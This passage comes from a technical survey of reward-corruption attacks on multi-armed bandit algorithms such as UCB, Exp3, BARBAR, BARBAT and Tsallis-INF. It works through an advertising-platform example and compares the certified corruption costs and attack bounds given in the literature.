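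A learner whose clean regret grows more slowly than T on every honest platform cannot avoid this outcome. The clicks it receives are exactly those of an honest platform where ad 3 is the best ad, so it must end up showing ad 3 almost all the time. A learner that always showed ad 1 would be unaffected, but it would have high regret wherever ad 1 was not the best.

The attacker can halve her cost by also raising ad 3. She chooses about a fifth of all rounds, each one where the viewer would click on ad 1 but not on ad 3, and reports the opposite for both ads. She also erases ad 2's click in half of these rounds. All three ads now have an apparent click rate of 0.4, and a few more swaps put ad 3 ahead. The attack costs a little over 2,000 in total and does about 4,000 in damage. So if the bound uses all-arm corruption, α must be at least 2 for any learner with sublinear clean regret. With α =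 2 and A(T) = 300, the certified cost of 1,850 would be close to the cost of this attack.

Smaller budgets also cause damage in proportion to their size. Gupta and colleagues take two arms with fixed rewards of 0 and 1, and an attacker who swaps the rewards with probability 1/2 in each of the first 2C rounds, for a total corruption of about C. The two arms then look identical, so the learner can only guess and loses about C over those rounds. Lykouris and colleagues make a similar argument in which the arms look identical for C rounds and the learner loses C/2. Both arguments apply to every learner, including one that knows C in advance and one with poor clean regret.

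The coefficient α can be much larger in other settings. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a model in which an arm's expected reward is a curved function of its features. In its lower bound, a true reward of 1 occurs with probability p, where p is at most 1/4, and the attacker uses one unit of corruption to replace each one. Interfering for n rounds therefore takes np units on average, while each round adds 1/2 − p to the regret. If np is at most C/4, the attacker stays within a budget of C with probability at least 3/4, by Markov's inequality. The regret is then at least C/(32p). With p = 0.01, this is about three units of regret per unit of corruption, and the ratio rises as p falls.

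### The price of logarithmic clean regret

The swapping attack harms the learner only while the attacker keeps corrupting rewards. Lykouris and colleagues show that the damage can outlast the corruption if the learner has logarithmic clean regret. Their Theorem 4 applies to learners whose clean regret with two arms is at most c log T/Δ for some constant c. For any ε < ε′ between 0 and 1, an attacker can cause such a learner regret of order C with constant probability, for some corruption level C between T^ε and T^ε′.

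1. Consider an honest problem in which arm 1 has mean 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 has mean 1/2, with Δ at most 1/6. Because its clean regret is logarithmic, the learner pulls arm 1 at most c log T/Δ² times on average.
2. Divide the rounds between T^ε and T^ε′ into intervals that run from some round C to round 3C. There are on the order of log T intervals, so in at least one of them the average number of pulls of arm 1 is below a constant that does not grow with T.
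3. Now let arm 1's true mean be 1/2 + Δ, which makes it the better arm. For the first C rounds, the attacker makes its mean look like 1/2 − Δ. Then she stops.
4. Up to round C, the learner sees what it would have seen in the honest problem. Between rounds C and 3C, it pulls arm 1 only a few times. With constant probability, those few honest rewards do not reveal the change, and it stays with arm 2.

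The theorem measures regret in corrupted rewards. By that measure, the learner gains at most 1.1ΔC relative to arm 1 during the first C rounds, because arm 2 appears better then. It loses about 1.9ΔC between rounds C and 3C and can recover at most log T afterwards, which leaves a loss of about 0.8ΔC. True regret is higher, at roughly 3ΔC, because arm 2 was worse from the start. With Δ = 1/6 and C = 1,000, the attacker alters about 333 rewards and the learner loses about 500 by round 3,000.

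The constant probability in this proof is extremely small (about 2^(−159) for Δ = 1/6, c = 1 and ε′ − ε = 1/2), so the theorem describes growth rates but not what an attacker could achieve in practice. For true regret, the swapping argument already gives the same growth with a probability of about one half. Theorem 4 matters more for regret in corrupted rewards, which Exp3 keeps to order √T however much corruption there is. A learner with logarithmic clean regret cannot match that once C is larger than √T. Lykouris and colleagues extend the result, in a slightly weaker form, to learners whose clean regret grows a little more slowly than log² T.

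Liu, Li and Li prove that any learner with near-optimal clean regret has expected true regret at least of order E[C] on some instances. They describe a lower bound on true regret itself, rather than its expectation, as an open question, although Gupta and colleagues' swapping argument appears to provide one that holds with constant probability.

### Damage that the attacker can cause for free

The certified cost is zero for any damage up to A(T). With A(T) = 300, the regret bound does not rule out an attacker who makes the platform lose 300 clicks with almost no corruption. The certified cost of a takeover is also zero until ΔT exceeds A(T), which takes more than 3,000 rounds for ad 2, with its gap of 0.1.

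This is a particular problem when the target is nearly as good as the best arm. Suppose ad 2's click rate were 0.59, a gap of only 0.01. If it took over for 10,000 rounds, the platform would lose 100 clicks. The certified cost would be zero, even though ad 2's advertiser would receive almost all the showings.

Such a takeover does require less corruption, even against the most robust learner. Over a million rounds, an attacker could erase about 30,000 clicks to lower ad 1's apparent rate from 0.6 to 0.57. This puts ad 2 ahead by 0.02, a difference that takes a good learner on the order of 35,000 showings of ad 1 to detect. To give ad 3 the same lead by the same method, she would have to erase at least 420,000 clicks. In either case, the promoted ad would get nearly a million showings.

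Even as the gap shrinks to zero, an attack of this kind needs corruption of at least order √T, which is still a vanishing fraction of T. This is because the target has to look better to the learner, which can detect only differences larger than about 1/√T over T rounds.

The protection is weak because a regret bound limits lost reward, not how often the learner pulls a particular arm. For an arm with a gap Δ below 1/√T, the analysis by Lykouris and colleagues allows the learner to pull the arm in every round, since this loses at most ΔT in reward, which is less than √T. A platform that cares about which advertiser it shows, and not only about its total clicks, needs a different guarantee.

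### Which attackers the certified cost applies to

The certified cost applies only to the type of attacker in the regret bound, so a bound for before-choice attackers does not cover one who sees the pulled arm. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that, for any learner, there is a two-arm problem in which an after-choice attacker can cause linear regret with corruption of twice the clean regret. If the clean regret is at most 300 over 100,000 rounds, corruption of 600 causes damage of about 12,200. Inverting a before-choice bound with α = 2 would wrongly suggest that this damage requires corruption of at least 5,950.

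The certified cost also uses the same measure of corruption as the regret bound. If that measure is all-arm corruption, a certified cost of 1,850 does not mean that the attacker must get 1,850 false clicks into the platform's records. A certified cost in pulled-arm corruption holds under both measures.

Some algorithms also require a corruption budget C₀ as input, and their guarantee holds only if the corruption stays within it. Inverting such a guarantee gives a single threshold. With C₀ = 500, A(T) = 300 and α = 2, any damage above 1,300 clicks requires corruption of more than 500. The guarantee therefore gives the same lower bound on corruption for a loss of all 4,000 clicks as for a loss of 1,301.

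## Algorithms that force a linear cost on an attacker who cannot see the choice

Successive elimination is easy to poison because it discards arms permanently on early evidence. As Lykouris and colleagues point out, corrupting on the order of log T early rounds is enough to make it discard the best arm. Three kinds of learner avoid this. They all choose arms partly at random, so an attacker who must act before seeing the choice cannot target the rounds in which the learner pulls a particular arm.

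### The multi-layer race

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of successive elimination in parallel and call them layers. Each layer keeps its own averages, pull counts and list of discarded arms. For T rounds there are about log₂ T layers, or about 20 for a million rounds.

1. The learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Layer 1 also gets the small probability left over.
2. Among the arms the layer has not discarded, the learner pulls the one that the layer has pulled least. If the layer has none left, it pulls an arm from the lowest-numbered layer that does.
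3. It updates the layer's average for that arm.
4. If one arm's confidence interval now lies wholly below another's, the learner discards the lower arm from this layer and from every lower-numbered layer.

Layer 1 gets about half of all rounds and learns quickly, while layer 10 gets only one round in 1,024. If the attacker spends 1,000 units of corruption without knowing which layer the learner will pick, less than one unit reaches layer 10 on average. Lykouris and colleagues first analyse a simpler version for a known C, with one fast layer and one slow layer that the learner picks with probability 1/C. With probability 1 − δ, the corruption that reaches the slow layer while it is still exploring is at most ln(1/δ) + 3. For δ = 0.05 this bound is about 6, however large C is, so slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to account for the corruption.

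Layers numbered above log₂ C therefore behave almost as they would with uncorrupted rewards. Step 4, which Lykouris and colleagues call global elimination, lets these layers override the faster ones. Suppose the attacker uses 1,000 false clicks to make the fast layers discard ad 1 and keep ad 3. Layer 10 still has ad 1, and once it has enough evidence against ad 3, the learner discards ad 3 from all the faster layers too.

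The trouble is how long this takes. Ignoring constants, layer 10 needs log T/Δ² pulls of each ad to reject ad 3, which is 86 for a million rounds. It takes turns among three ads, so it needs about 260 rounds of its own, and these take about 265,000 rounds of play to come up. Until then, the fast layers may show ad 3 every time, at a loss of up to 106,000 clicks. In general, a suboptimal arm can cost

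(K · C · log T/Δ²) · Δ = K · C · log T/Δ,

and this is where the multiplicative bound comes from. The high-probability version has one more logarithm, because a rarely picked layer sometimes takes much longer than average to come up.

Inverting that version guarantees only that an attacker needs at least about 33 false clicks for ad 3 to take over across a million rounds, with δ = 0.05 and constants ignored. Promoting ad 3 under UCB takes about 3,040 false clicks over the same horizon, so the guarantee does not establish that the race is harder to poison than UCB. The guaranteed minimum grows almost linearly in T, while the number of false clicks needed under UCB grows only like log T, but on these figures the guaranteed minimum does not overtake UCB's number until about 200 million rounds.

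This inversion needs a bound on true regret, whereas Lykouris and colleagues define regret in corrupted rewards. Their proof still bounds true regret, because it limits how often the learner pulls each suboptimal arm and multiplies that count by the arm's gap. They also remark that the same guarantee holds for uncorrupted rewards.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replace the layers with a single sequence of epochs. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), starts with a gap estimate of 1 for every arm. In epoch m, it does the following.

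1. For each arm, it sets a planned number of pulls n = λ/(gap estimate)², where λ is a large factor that depends only logarithmically on K/δ and even more weakly on T.
2. The epoch lasts N rounds, where N is the sum of the planned pulls. In each round, the learner pulls an arm at random, with probability n/N.
3. At the end, it divides each arm's total observed reward in the epoch by n.
4. It estimates the best mean cautiously, by subtracting a sixteenth of each arm's old gap estimate from the arm's average and taking the highest result.
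5. An arm's new gap estimate is the difference between this best mean and the arm's average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

Suppose the gap estimates for the three ads are accurate. In epoch 4, ads 1 and 2 both have the minimum estimate of 1/8 and ad 3 has an estimate of 0.4, so ad 3 gets about 5% of the rounds. By epoch 7 the minimum has fallen to 1/64, so ad 1 gets 97.5% of the rounds and ad 3 gets 0.15%. No ad is ever dropped, because even one with an estimated gap of 1 gets about λ pulls in every epoch. Honest rewards can therefore restore an ad that looked bad because of corruption.

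Random pulling limits how far the attacker can move an arm's average reward. Suppose she uses corruption C_m in an epoch of N rounds, and the learner pulls the arm n times on average. She must choose her changes to the arm's rewards before the learner draws an arm, so on average only a fraction n/N of them fall on rounds in which the learner pulls it. They change the arm's total reward by at most about C_m · n/N. The learner divides that total by n, so the average moves by at most about C_m/N. Gupta and colleagues prove that with high probability it moves by at most 2C_m/N plus sampling error, even for an arm the learner rarely pulls. In epoch 7, falsifying rewards in 1% of the rounds moves ad 3's average by about 0.01.

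To make the learner badly misjudge an arm with gap Δ, the attacker therefore needs corruption of order ΔN in one epoch, which lasts at least λ · 4^(m−1) rounds. In the next epoch, the learner pulls the misjudged arm at most λ · 4^m times, so it loses at most about four times the corruption used, apart from constant factors. Some of the error carries over into later epochs, because a wrong gap estimate also changes how many pulls the next average is based on. The proof shows that this effect shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch while the maximum number of pulls grows by a factor of 4, so the remaining damage halves each epoch and the total stays of order C per arm.

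Under all-arm corruption, the attacker can mislead the learner about every arm for the price of one. This is how the K arises in the bound

KC + Σ (log T/Δ) · log((K/δ) log T),

again ignoring constants. This bound already limits true regret, so inverting it needs no conversion. The certified cost of a takeover is of order ΔT/K.

### An attack that does cost BARBAR a factor K

The factor K in the bound reflects a loss the learner can actually incur. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, arm 1 always pays 1 and the other arms always pay 0. After several honest epochs, nearly all pulls go to arm 1, and epoch c lasts about λ · 4^(c−1) rounds, close to the minimum. The attacker reports 0 for arm 1 throughout this epoch, so the corruption C equals the epoch's length. All arms then look the same, and every gap estimate drops to the minimum. In the next epoch, the learner pulls each arm λ · 4^c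 times, or about 4C, and loses about 4(K − 1)C.

With ten arms, each unit of corruption causes about 36 units of damage. If the run ends with that epoch, the attacker has corrupted about 2.4% of the rounds and the learner has lost about 87% of the reward it could have had. The regret is linear, but the learner spreads its pulls evenly, so the attack is not a takeover. Making a worthless arm look best by corrupting rewards throughout the run would take corruption of about T/2.

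Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor K when the learner has extra information, so they suspected that a better algorithm could avoid it in general, but they left that question open. If the learner knows the best arm's mean, it can compare the other arms with that value. In the example, it would still find that they are 1 worse than the best, even while arm 1 appears to give no reward. It also helps to know the smallest gap, the total corruption, or that all the corruption comes at the start.

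### Epochs whose length the attacker cannot change

The attack works because the learner's gap estimates determine how long an epoch lasts. BARBAT, the algorithm in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025), fixes the length of epoch m in advance at about Kλ · 4^(m−1) rounds. It allocates pulls to each arm as BARBAR does, but gives all the remaining rounds to the arm that had the best average in the previous epoch.

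Each epoch is now long enough to dilute the corruption K times as much as BARBAR's shortest epochs do. In the ten-arm example, the attacker would have to corrupt ten times as many rounds to hide arm 1's rewards for a whole epoch. In the next epoch, each arm would still get at most λ · 4^c planned pulls, which is now 4C/K. Over all K arms, the total damage is about 4C, which doesn't grow with K.

Giving all the spare rounds to one arm is risky, because the attacker may have made the wrong arm look best. But making an arm with gap Δ look best requires corruption of order Δ times the epoch's length. The next epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long, so the learner again loses at most a constant multiple of C. Hu and Chen also lower the failure probability with each epoch, which keeps the clean regret low and lets the learner run without knowing T.

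Their bound on average true regret is of order

C + Σ log T · log(KT)/Δ + K · log(1/Δ_min) · log(K/Δ_min)/Δ_min,

where Δ_min is the smallest gap. The certified cost of a takeover is therefore of order ΔT, as large as it can be up to a constant.

Others had removed K from the corruption term before Hu and Chen, who present this as the solution to Gupta and colleagues' open problem. Liu, Li and Li did so in 2021, and *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) claims the same improvement even for a single learner. BARBAT mainly improves the clean regret. Hu and Chen give the 2024 bound as C + K log²T/Δ_min, which treats every arm as if it had the smallest gap. For the three ads over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the clean part is about 2,800 in BARBAT's bound and about 5,700 in the 2024 bound. BARBAT's last term does not grow with T, but it also treats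 every arm as if it had the smallest gap, and with many arms it can be the largest part of the bound for a long time.

Platforms often update their choices in batches, which lowers the certified cost. For a learner that works in M batches, Hu and Chen's bound multiplies C by T^(1/(M+3)), which is about 3.2 with nine batches and a million rounds. This is plausibly because batch lengths must grow faster when there are fewer batches, so a mistake the attacker induces in one batch lasts longer relative to the corruption she used to induce it.

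### Best-of-both-worlds learners

Tsallis-INF is a best-of-both-worlds algorithm, meaning its regret is near-optimal both when rewards come from fixed distributions and when an adversary chooses them freely. It uses no epochs or confidence intervals, and the learner does not have to know which case it is in.

It works with losses, where a click is a loss of 0 and no click is a loss of 1.

1. The learner keeps a running total of estimated losses for each arm. After a pull, it divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm and adds the result to the arm's total.
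2. In round t, it pulls each arm with probability 4/(η · (total − x))², where η = 2/√t and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds when the learner did not see the arm's loss. On average, each total grows by the arm's reported loss in every round, however rarely the learner pulls it. Ito notes that the corresponding identity can fail if the attacker sees the draw before acting.

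After 10,000 honest rounds, ad 3's total is about 4,000 higher than ad 1's, and the learner shows ad 3 with probability about 1 in 1,700. This is close to 1/(Δ²t). Adding 1/(Δ²t) over all T rounds gives (log T)/Δ² pulls, about as many as a good learner needs.

A rough calculation puts the learner's loss from corruption at about 2C, regardless of the number of arms. The attacker can shift the difference between two arms' totals by at most 2C on average. Uncorrupted losses move the difference back by Δ per round, so the learner recovers after about 2C/Δ rounds, losing about Δ in each. This calculation ignores the noise in the totals, which is large because the learner divides by small probabilities.

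Zimmert and Seldin's proof in *Tsallis-INF* avoids the noise by using two inequalities for regret in corrupted rewards. Here R′ is that regret, and w is the average probability of pulling a given suboptimal arm in round t. Without constants and smaller terms, the argument is as follows.

1. The standard analysis for freely chosen rewards shows that R′ is at most the sum of √(w/t) over rounds and suboptimal arms.
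2. R′ is also at least the true regret minus 2C, and the true regret is the sum of Δw.
3. For any θ between 0 and 1, R′ equals (1 + θ)R′ − θR′. Applying step 1 to the first part and step 2 to the second shows that R′ is at most the sum of 2√(w/t) − θΔw, plus 2θC.
4. Whatever w is, 2√(w/t) − θΔw cannot exceed 1/(θΔt). The sum over rounds and arms is therefore at most L/θ, where L is the sum of log T/Δ.
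5. This gives R′ ≤ L/θ + 2θC. For small C, θ = 1 gives L + 2C. For larger C, θ = √(L/(2C)) gives 2√(2CL).

Many other algorithms have a bound of this form. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022) observe in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* that this method typically turns a regret of R without corruption into R + √(CR) with corruption C.

### What the square-root bound certifies

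Inverting a square-root bound as if it limited true regret gives an impossible cost, as the earlier calculation for 10,000 rounds showed. Zimmert and Seldin's bound, with the constants from their theorem, is about 2√(440C) + 1,194 for the three ads over a million rounds when C is large. Inverting it this way would put the cost of a takeover by ad 3 at 90 million, but somewhat more than 200,000 is enough.

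Converting to true regret adds 2C to both this bound and that of Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda. Since √(CR) is at most (C + R)/2, a bound of R + √(CR) becomes at most 1.5R + 2.5C for true regret. This gives a linear certified cost with no factor of K.

For takeovers, the calculation is even simpler. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) proves a worst-case bound on Tsallis-INF's regret, measured in corrupted rewards, that holds for any amount of corruption. For three arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 3,900. Average true regret is therefore at most 3,900 + 2C, which gives these certified costs.

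| Target | Clicks lost in a takeover | Certified cost | Corruption that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad 2 | 100,000 | 48,000 | somewhat over 50,000 |
| Ad 3 | 400,000 | 198,000 | somewhat over 200,000 |

These figures include all the constants, and they leave little room for either a better attack or a better guarantee.

Exp3 also has a worst-case bound of order √T, so it too guarantees that a takeover requires corruption linear in T. Tsallis-INF has much lower clean regret over long horizons, so it protects better against smaller losses. The square-root bound with 2C added guarantees that an attacker needs corruption of at least about 1,180 to make the platform lose 5,000 clicks in a million rounds, while the worst-case bound guarantees only about 540.

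Masoudian and Seldin also sharpen the square-root bound for large C. This hardly affects the certified cost, because at that size the 2C from the conversion is much larger than the term they improve. Ito proves that no algorithm's worst-case regret in corrupted rewards can grow more slowly than √(CK/Δ). His lower bound uses an attacker who makes the arms harder to tell apart by narrowing the gaps between them.

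Tsallis-INF's logarithmic bound assumes a single best arm before corruption. Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that the algorithm does not need this assumption, and Ito cites a proof of similar bounds for several best arms. The worst-case bound does not use the assumption, so the certified costs in the table do not depend on it.

Some corruption does no harm under this analysis. If the attacker shifts the expected rewards of all arms by the same amount in a round, the gaps stay the same, and Zimmert and Seldin's bound holds as if C were zero. They built an environment where the means change but the gaps do not, and found that UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret there.

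### Low click rates

A lower clean regret matters most when the gaps are small, as with realistic click rates. If two ads have click rates of 1% and 0.5%, a platform that shows the worse one for a million rounds loses 5,000 clicks. Masoudian and Seldin's worst-case bound allows a loss of about 2,900 clicks even without corruption, so the attacker's certified cost is only about 1,050.

Ito and colleagues improve on this by using the variance of the rewards, which is small when clicks are rare. The leading term of their clean regret has 4σ²/Δ plus a smaller correction, instead of the 4/Δ in one version of Tsallis-INF, where σ² is the variance of the suboptimal arm. For these two ads the leading term is about 130 clicks, ignoring terms that grow more slowly than log T. Much less of the 5,000-click loss could then occur without any corruption.

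### How the guarantees compare

The table states each bound in terms of true regret and omits constants other than the 2 in the last row. In the last column, Δ is the target's gap, and the costs assume that ΔT is much larger than the clean regret.

| Learner | Regret in the paper | Guarantee holds | Clean regret | Added by corruption | Certified cost of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer race | corrupted rewards | with high probability | log T · log(KT/δ) · Σ 1/Δ | KC · log²(KT/δ) · Σ 1/Δ | ΔT/(K · log²(KT/δ) · Σ 1/Δ) |
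| BARBAR | true rewards | with high probability | log T · log((K/δ) log T) · Σ 1/Δ | KC | ΔT/K |
| BARBAT | true rewards | on average | log T · log(KT) · Σ 1/Δ, plus a term without T | C | ΔT |
| Tsallis-INF | corrupted rewards | on average | log T · Σ 1/Δ | 2C + √(CL) | ΔT/2 |

Papers do not always account for the difference in definitions. Zimmert and Seldin describe their bound as an improvement on Gupta and colleagues', and Masoudian and Seldin list the two together, although one concerns corrupted rewards and the other true rewards. After conversion, the Tsallis-INF bound is still better, but by a factor of order K and some logarithms rather than by a square root. Hu and Chen do convert before comparing, and they argue that BARBAT needs less computation because Tsallis-INF has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. For an ordinary bandit this takes little computation, since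 Zimmert and Seldin report that a few steps of Newton's method are enough.

The two learners without the factor K have guarantees that hold only on average. With a budget of 100,000, an attacker cannot be sure of promoting ad 3 against Tsallis-INF, but the bound does not rule out success in up to 51% of runs. BARBAR's guarantee limits the chance of a takeover below its certified cost to δ, though that cost is K times lower. A high-probability version of Tsallis-INF's guarantees may be hard to obtain. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang (2016) that no algorithm can combine optimal clean regret with an optimal high-probability bound against freely chosen rewards. That result concerns regret measured in corrupted rewards, so it does not rule out a high-probability bound on true regret that grows like C.

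## Why an attacker who sees the choice never pays much more than the clean regret

To make ad 2 dominate Tsallis-INF's choices over a million rounds, a before-choice attacker has to falsify at least 48,000 clicks, while an after-choice attacker can do it with fewer than 5,000. The after-choice attacker doesn't need a flaw in the algorithm, because a learner that reliably finds the best arm will also reliably find the arm she has made look best.

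### The general attack

Suppose the attacker knows the arms' true means and wants to promote a target arm with gap Δ. She chooses a margin ε and does not change the target's rewards. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, she lowers the reward by enough, on average, to put that arm's mean ε below the target's.

1. The learner now faces what looks like an ordinary bandit problem. The target is the best arm, and every other arm has a gap of at least ε.
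2. Let R(T) be the learner's regret guarantee for this altered problem. Each pull of a non-target arm adds at least ε to the regret, so the learner makes at most R(T)/ε such pulls on average.
3. No arm's mean exceeds the target's by more than Δ, so each of these pulls costs the attacker at most Δ + ε on average.
4. Her total corruption is therefore at most (Δ + ε) · R(T)/ε.

The learner pulls the target in at least T − R(T)/ε rounds, so its true regret is at least Δ · (T − R(T)/ε). If the margin ε equals the gap Δ, the attacker's total corruption is at most 2R(T).

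On the advertising platform, the attacker can erase every click that does not belong to the target, which makes the margin equal to the target's click rate. Masoudian and Seldin's worst-case bound for Tsallis-INF is about 3,900 for three arms and a million rounds, and it holds for any rewards, including the altered ones. The table compares the resulting ceilings with the certified costs for a before-choice attacker.

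| Target | Margin | Most showings of the other ads | Most clicks erased, after-choice attacker | Certified cost, before-choice attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad 2 | 0.5 | 7,800 | 4,680 | 48,000 |
| Ad 3 | 0.2 | 19,500 | 11,700 | 198,000 |

This method needs less corruption to take over a learner with lower clean regret, since halving R(T) halves the upper bound on the corruption required. The attacker may need much less than this bound. For example, Zuo's attack on UCB uses total corruption on the order of √(log T) when rewards are unbounded, while UCB's clean regret is on the order of log T.

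### The guarantee has to cover the altered rewards

Step 2 requires the learner to have low regret on the attacker's altered problem. Low regret on the true problem is not enough, because a platform that always showed ad 1 would have that too. A learner that does not know the best arm in advance needs a guarantee for every problem it might face, including the altered one.

R(T) also depends on the margin. If the clean regret is of order log T/gap for each suboptimal arm, altered gaps of ε make it about K log T/ε. The ceiling is then K(Δ + ε) · log T/ε², which grows as the margin shrinks. Jun and colleagues prove that for a fixed margin and any learner with logarithmic regret, the total corruption is of order log T times the sum of the leads plus margins.

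Rangi and colleagues prove a version for rewards between 0 and 1, in which the attacker replaces every non-target reward with zero. She doesn't have to know or estimate any means. The altered rewards have fixed distributions within the allowed range, so the learner's guarantee applies to them directly. If its clean regret is the sum of (log T)^p/Δ^q over the suboptimal arms, the total corruption is at most of order

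(K − 1) · (log T)^p/μ^(q+1),

where μ is the target's mean. One factor of 1/μ comes from converting regret into pulls, and the rest from the regret bound itself. For a learner with p = q = 1, the factor 1/μ² is 4 for ad 2 and 25 for ad 3.

An attacker who does not know the means can estimate them. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm. The attacker reduces each non-target reward by the arm's estimated lead over the target plus two allowances for sampling error, one for that arm and one for the target. These allowances are the β terms from the attack on ε-greedy. The paper's theorem bounds the total corruption at order log T times the sum of (lead + 4β(1)) over the non-target arms, where β(1) is the allowance after a single pull. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 4β(1) is about 1.25, so not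 knowing the means can more than double the bound when the lead is 1.

It is less clear that the learner's guarantee covers this attack. The amount subtracted depends on the history, so the altered rewards no longer have fixed distributions, and a regret bound proved only for fixed distributions does not strictly apply. The margin also shrinks towards zero as the estimates improve. In Liu and Shroff's simulations over 100,000 rounds, the attack did take over the learners, but against UCB it changed the rewards by much more in total than Jun and colleagues' tailored attack.

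Liu and Shroff also study a learner that updates in batches, such as a news site that revises its recommendations overnight. The attacker can see the whole day's records before changing any of them. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds of data, the attacker always found changes that made the learner choose the worst arm next with high probability. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. Each percentage is the square root of the sum of squared changes divided by the same quantity for the rewards, so it doesn't measure total corruption.

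### What the ceiling rules out

Wang and colleagues state that, for any learner with regret R(T) without an attack, an attacker who acts after seeing each choice can cause linear regret with corruption of order R(T). They adapt this result from Zuo and from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which concerns learners that predict rewards from features of the arms.

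This limits how slowly regret can grow with C when the learner does not know C in advance. Suppose a learner has a regret bound of order T^a + C^b. Its clean regret is then of order T^a, so corruption of that order can cause regret of order T. The bound can hold only if (T^a)^b is at least of order T, so b ≥ 1/a. If the clean regret is of order √T, the corruption term must be at least quadratic in C. For a multiplicative bound T^a · C^b, the same substitution gives b ≥ 1/a − 1, so a learner with clean regret √T cannot have a bound better than √T · C.

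If the clean regret is logarithmic, a corruption term that is a fixed power of C is too small for the bound to hold against an after-choice attacker, because every power of log T is eventually smaller than T. This rules out a bound like BARBAR's, which has logarithmic clean regret and a corruption term linear in C. Some learners come close to the ceiling on how much corruption the attacker needs. A learner that knows C can have a bound linear in C, but only because its clean regret bound already includes C.

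### Learners built for arbitrary rewards

Exp3 and similar algorithms have guarantees that hold for any sequence of rewards, including rewards an attacker has altered. This makes it easier to prove that an attack works. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) gives attacks for which the attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's clean regret grows.

Losses lie between 0 and 1. Before play begins, the attacker commits to reporting a loss of 1 for every non-target arm and leaving the target's losses unchanged. If the target's true loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, each non-target pull adds at least ρ to the regret measured in the altered losses. A learner whose clean regret is of order T^a therefore makes at most about T^a/ρ such pulls, and the attacker's total corruption is at most of the same order.

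Ma and Zhou tested this on Exp3 with two arms, a target whose loss is always 0.5 and a better arm whose loss is always 0. Over a million rounds without an attack, Exp3 pulled the target about 14,500 times, for a true regret of 7,250. With the attack, it pulled the target in 98.5% of rounds, and the total corruption was 14,500. The general formula gives the same total, 2 × 7,250, because the gap and the margin are both 0.5.

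They also attacked ExpRb, a robust version of Exp3 that takes a corruption budget as input.

| Budget ExpRb assumes | Share of rounds on the target | Corruption used |
|---|---|---|
| T^0.5 = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| T^0.7 ≈ 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
| T^0.9 ≈ 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |

The attacker exceeded the assumed budget every time, so the results do not contradict ExpRb's guarantee. Assuming a larger budget meant the attack required more corruption and was less effective. But ExpRb's regret bound includes a term of order K log T times the assumed budget, even if nobody attacks. For the largest budget, this term is about 7 million, ignoring constants, which is more than the learner could lose in a million rounds.

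### Promoting an arm that already looks as bad as possible

If the target's loss is always 1, the attacker cannot make the other arms look worse than the target. She also has to lower the target's losses in almost every round. In Ma and Zhou's attack, this reduction shrinks over time. In round t, the attacker reports a loss of at most 1 − t^(−s) for the target and 1 for every other arm.

By round T the margin has fallen to T^(−s), so a clean regret of order T^a allows up to about T^(a+s) non-target pulls. The changes to the target's losses add up to about T^(1−s). Raising s increases the first amount and reduces the second, and the two are of the same order at s = (1 − a)/2. The total corruption is then of order T^((1+a)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3. In simulations with losses of 1 and 0, the attack used 18,500 units of corruption over 100,000 rounds and 114,000 over a million. This sixfold increase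 is close to the factor of 5.6 expected from T^(3/4) growth. The learner pulled the target in 92.4% of the million rounds.

The same difficulty appears for UCB when the target's mean click rate μ is close to zero. *Beyond Reward Suppression* calculates that an attack relying on suppressing the other arms then costs about K log T/μ². This cost is no longer sublinear once μ falls to about √(K log T/T), which is 0.6% for three arms and a million rounds. In this case, the paper's own attack uses planted records, and about two thirds of its cost comes from improving the target.

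Ma and Zhou show that some learners do force the attacker to pay on the order of the clean regret. Exp3 has a learning rate η, which determines how strongly each observed loss changes the arms' probabilities. If an arm's true loss is always 0, their lemma implies that Exp3 pulls it on average at least

T/K − ηT · (average corruption of that arm's observed losses)

times, starting from equal probabilities. To reduce the arm to a vanishing share of rounds, the attacker therefore needs corruption of at least about 1/(Kη). For two arms and a million rounds, this is 500 with η = T^(−1/2) and about 15,800 with η = T^(−3/4). The slower learner is harder to poison, but its clean regret is also of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. For targets that already have the maximum loss, there is still a gap between this lower bound of T^a and the attack's T^((1+a)/2), which Ma and Zhou leave open.

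### Why the linear guarantees still hold

Exp3's regret bound guarantees that an attacker who acts before the learner chooses needs an amount of corruption linear in the number of rounds, yet 14,500 units were enough to take Exp3 over for a million rounds. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of corruption.

In Ma and Zhou's first experiment, the attacker planned in advance to raise the better arm's loss from 0 to 1 in every round. If a before-choice attacker followed the same plan, Exp3 would behave identically. But she would have to change the loss in all one million rounds, while the after-choice attacker changes it only in the 1.45% of rounds when the learner pulls that arm.

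| Attacker | Method | Total corruption |
|---|---|---|
| After-choice | raise the better arm's loss to 1 when pulled | 14,500 |
| Before-choice | raise the better arm's loss to 1 in every round | 1,000,000 |
| Before-choice | move both arms' losses to about 0.25 | somewhat over 250,000 |
| Before-choice | any method (certified cost) | at least about 243,000 |

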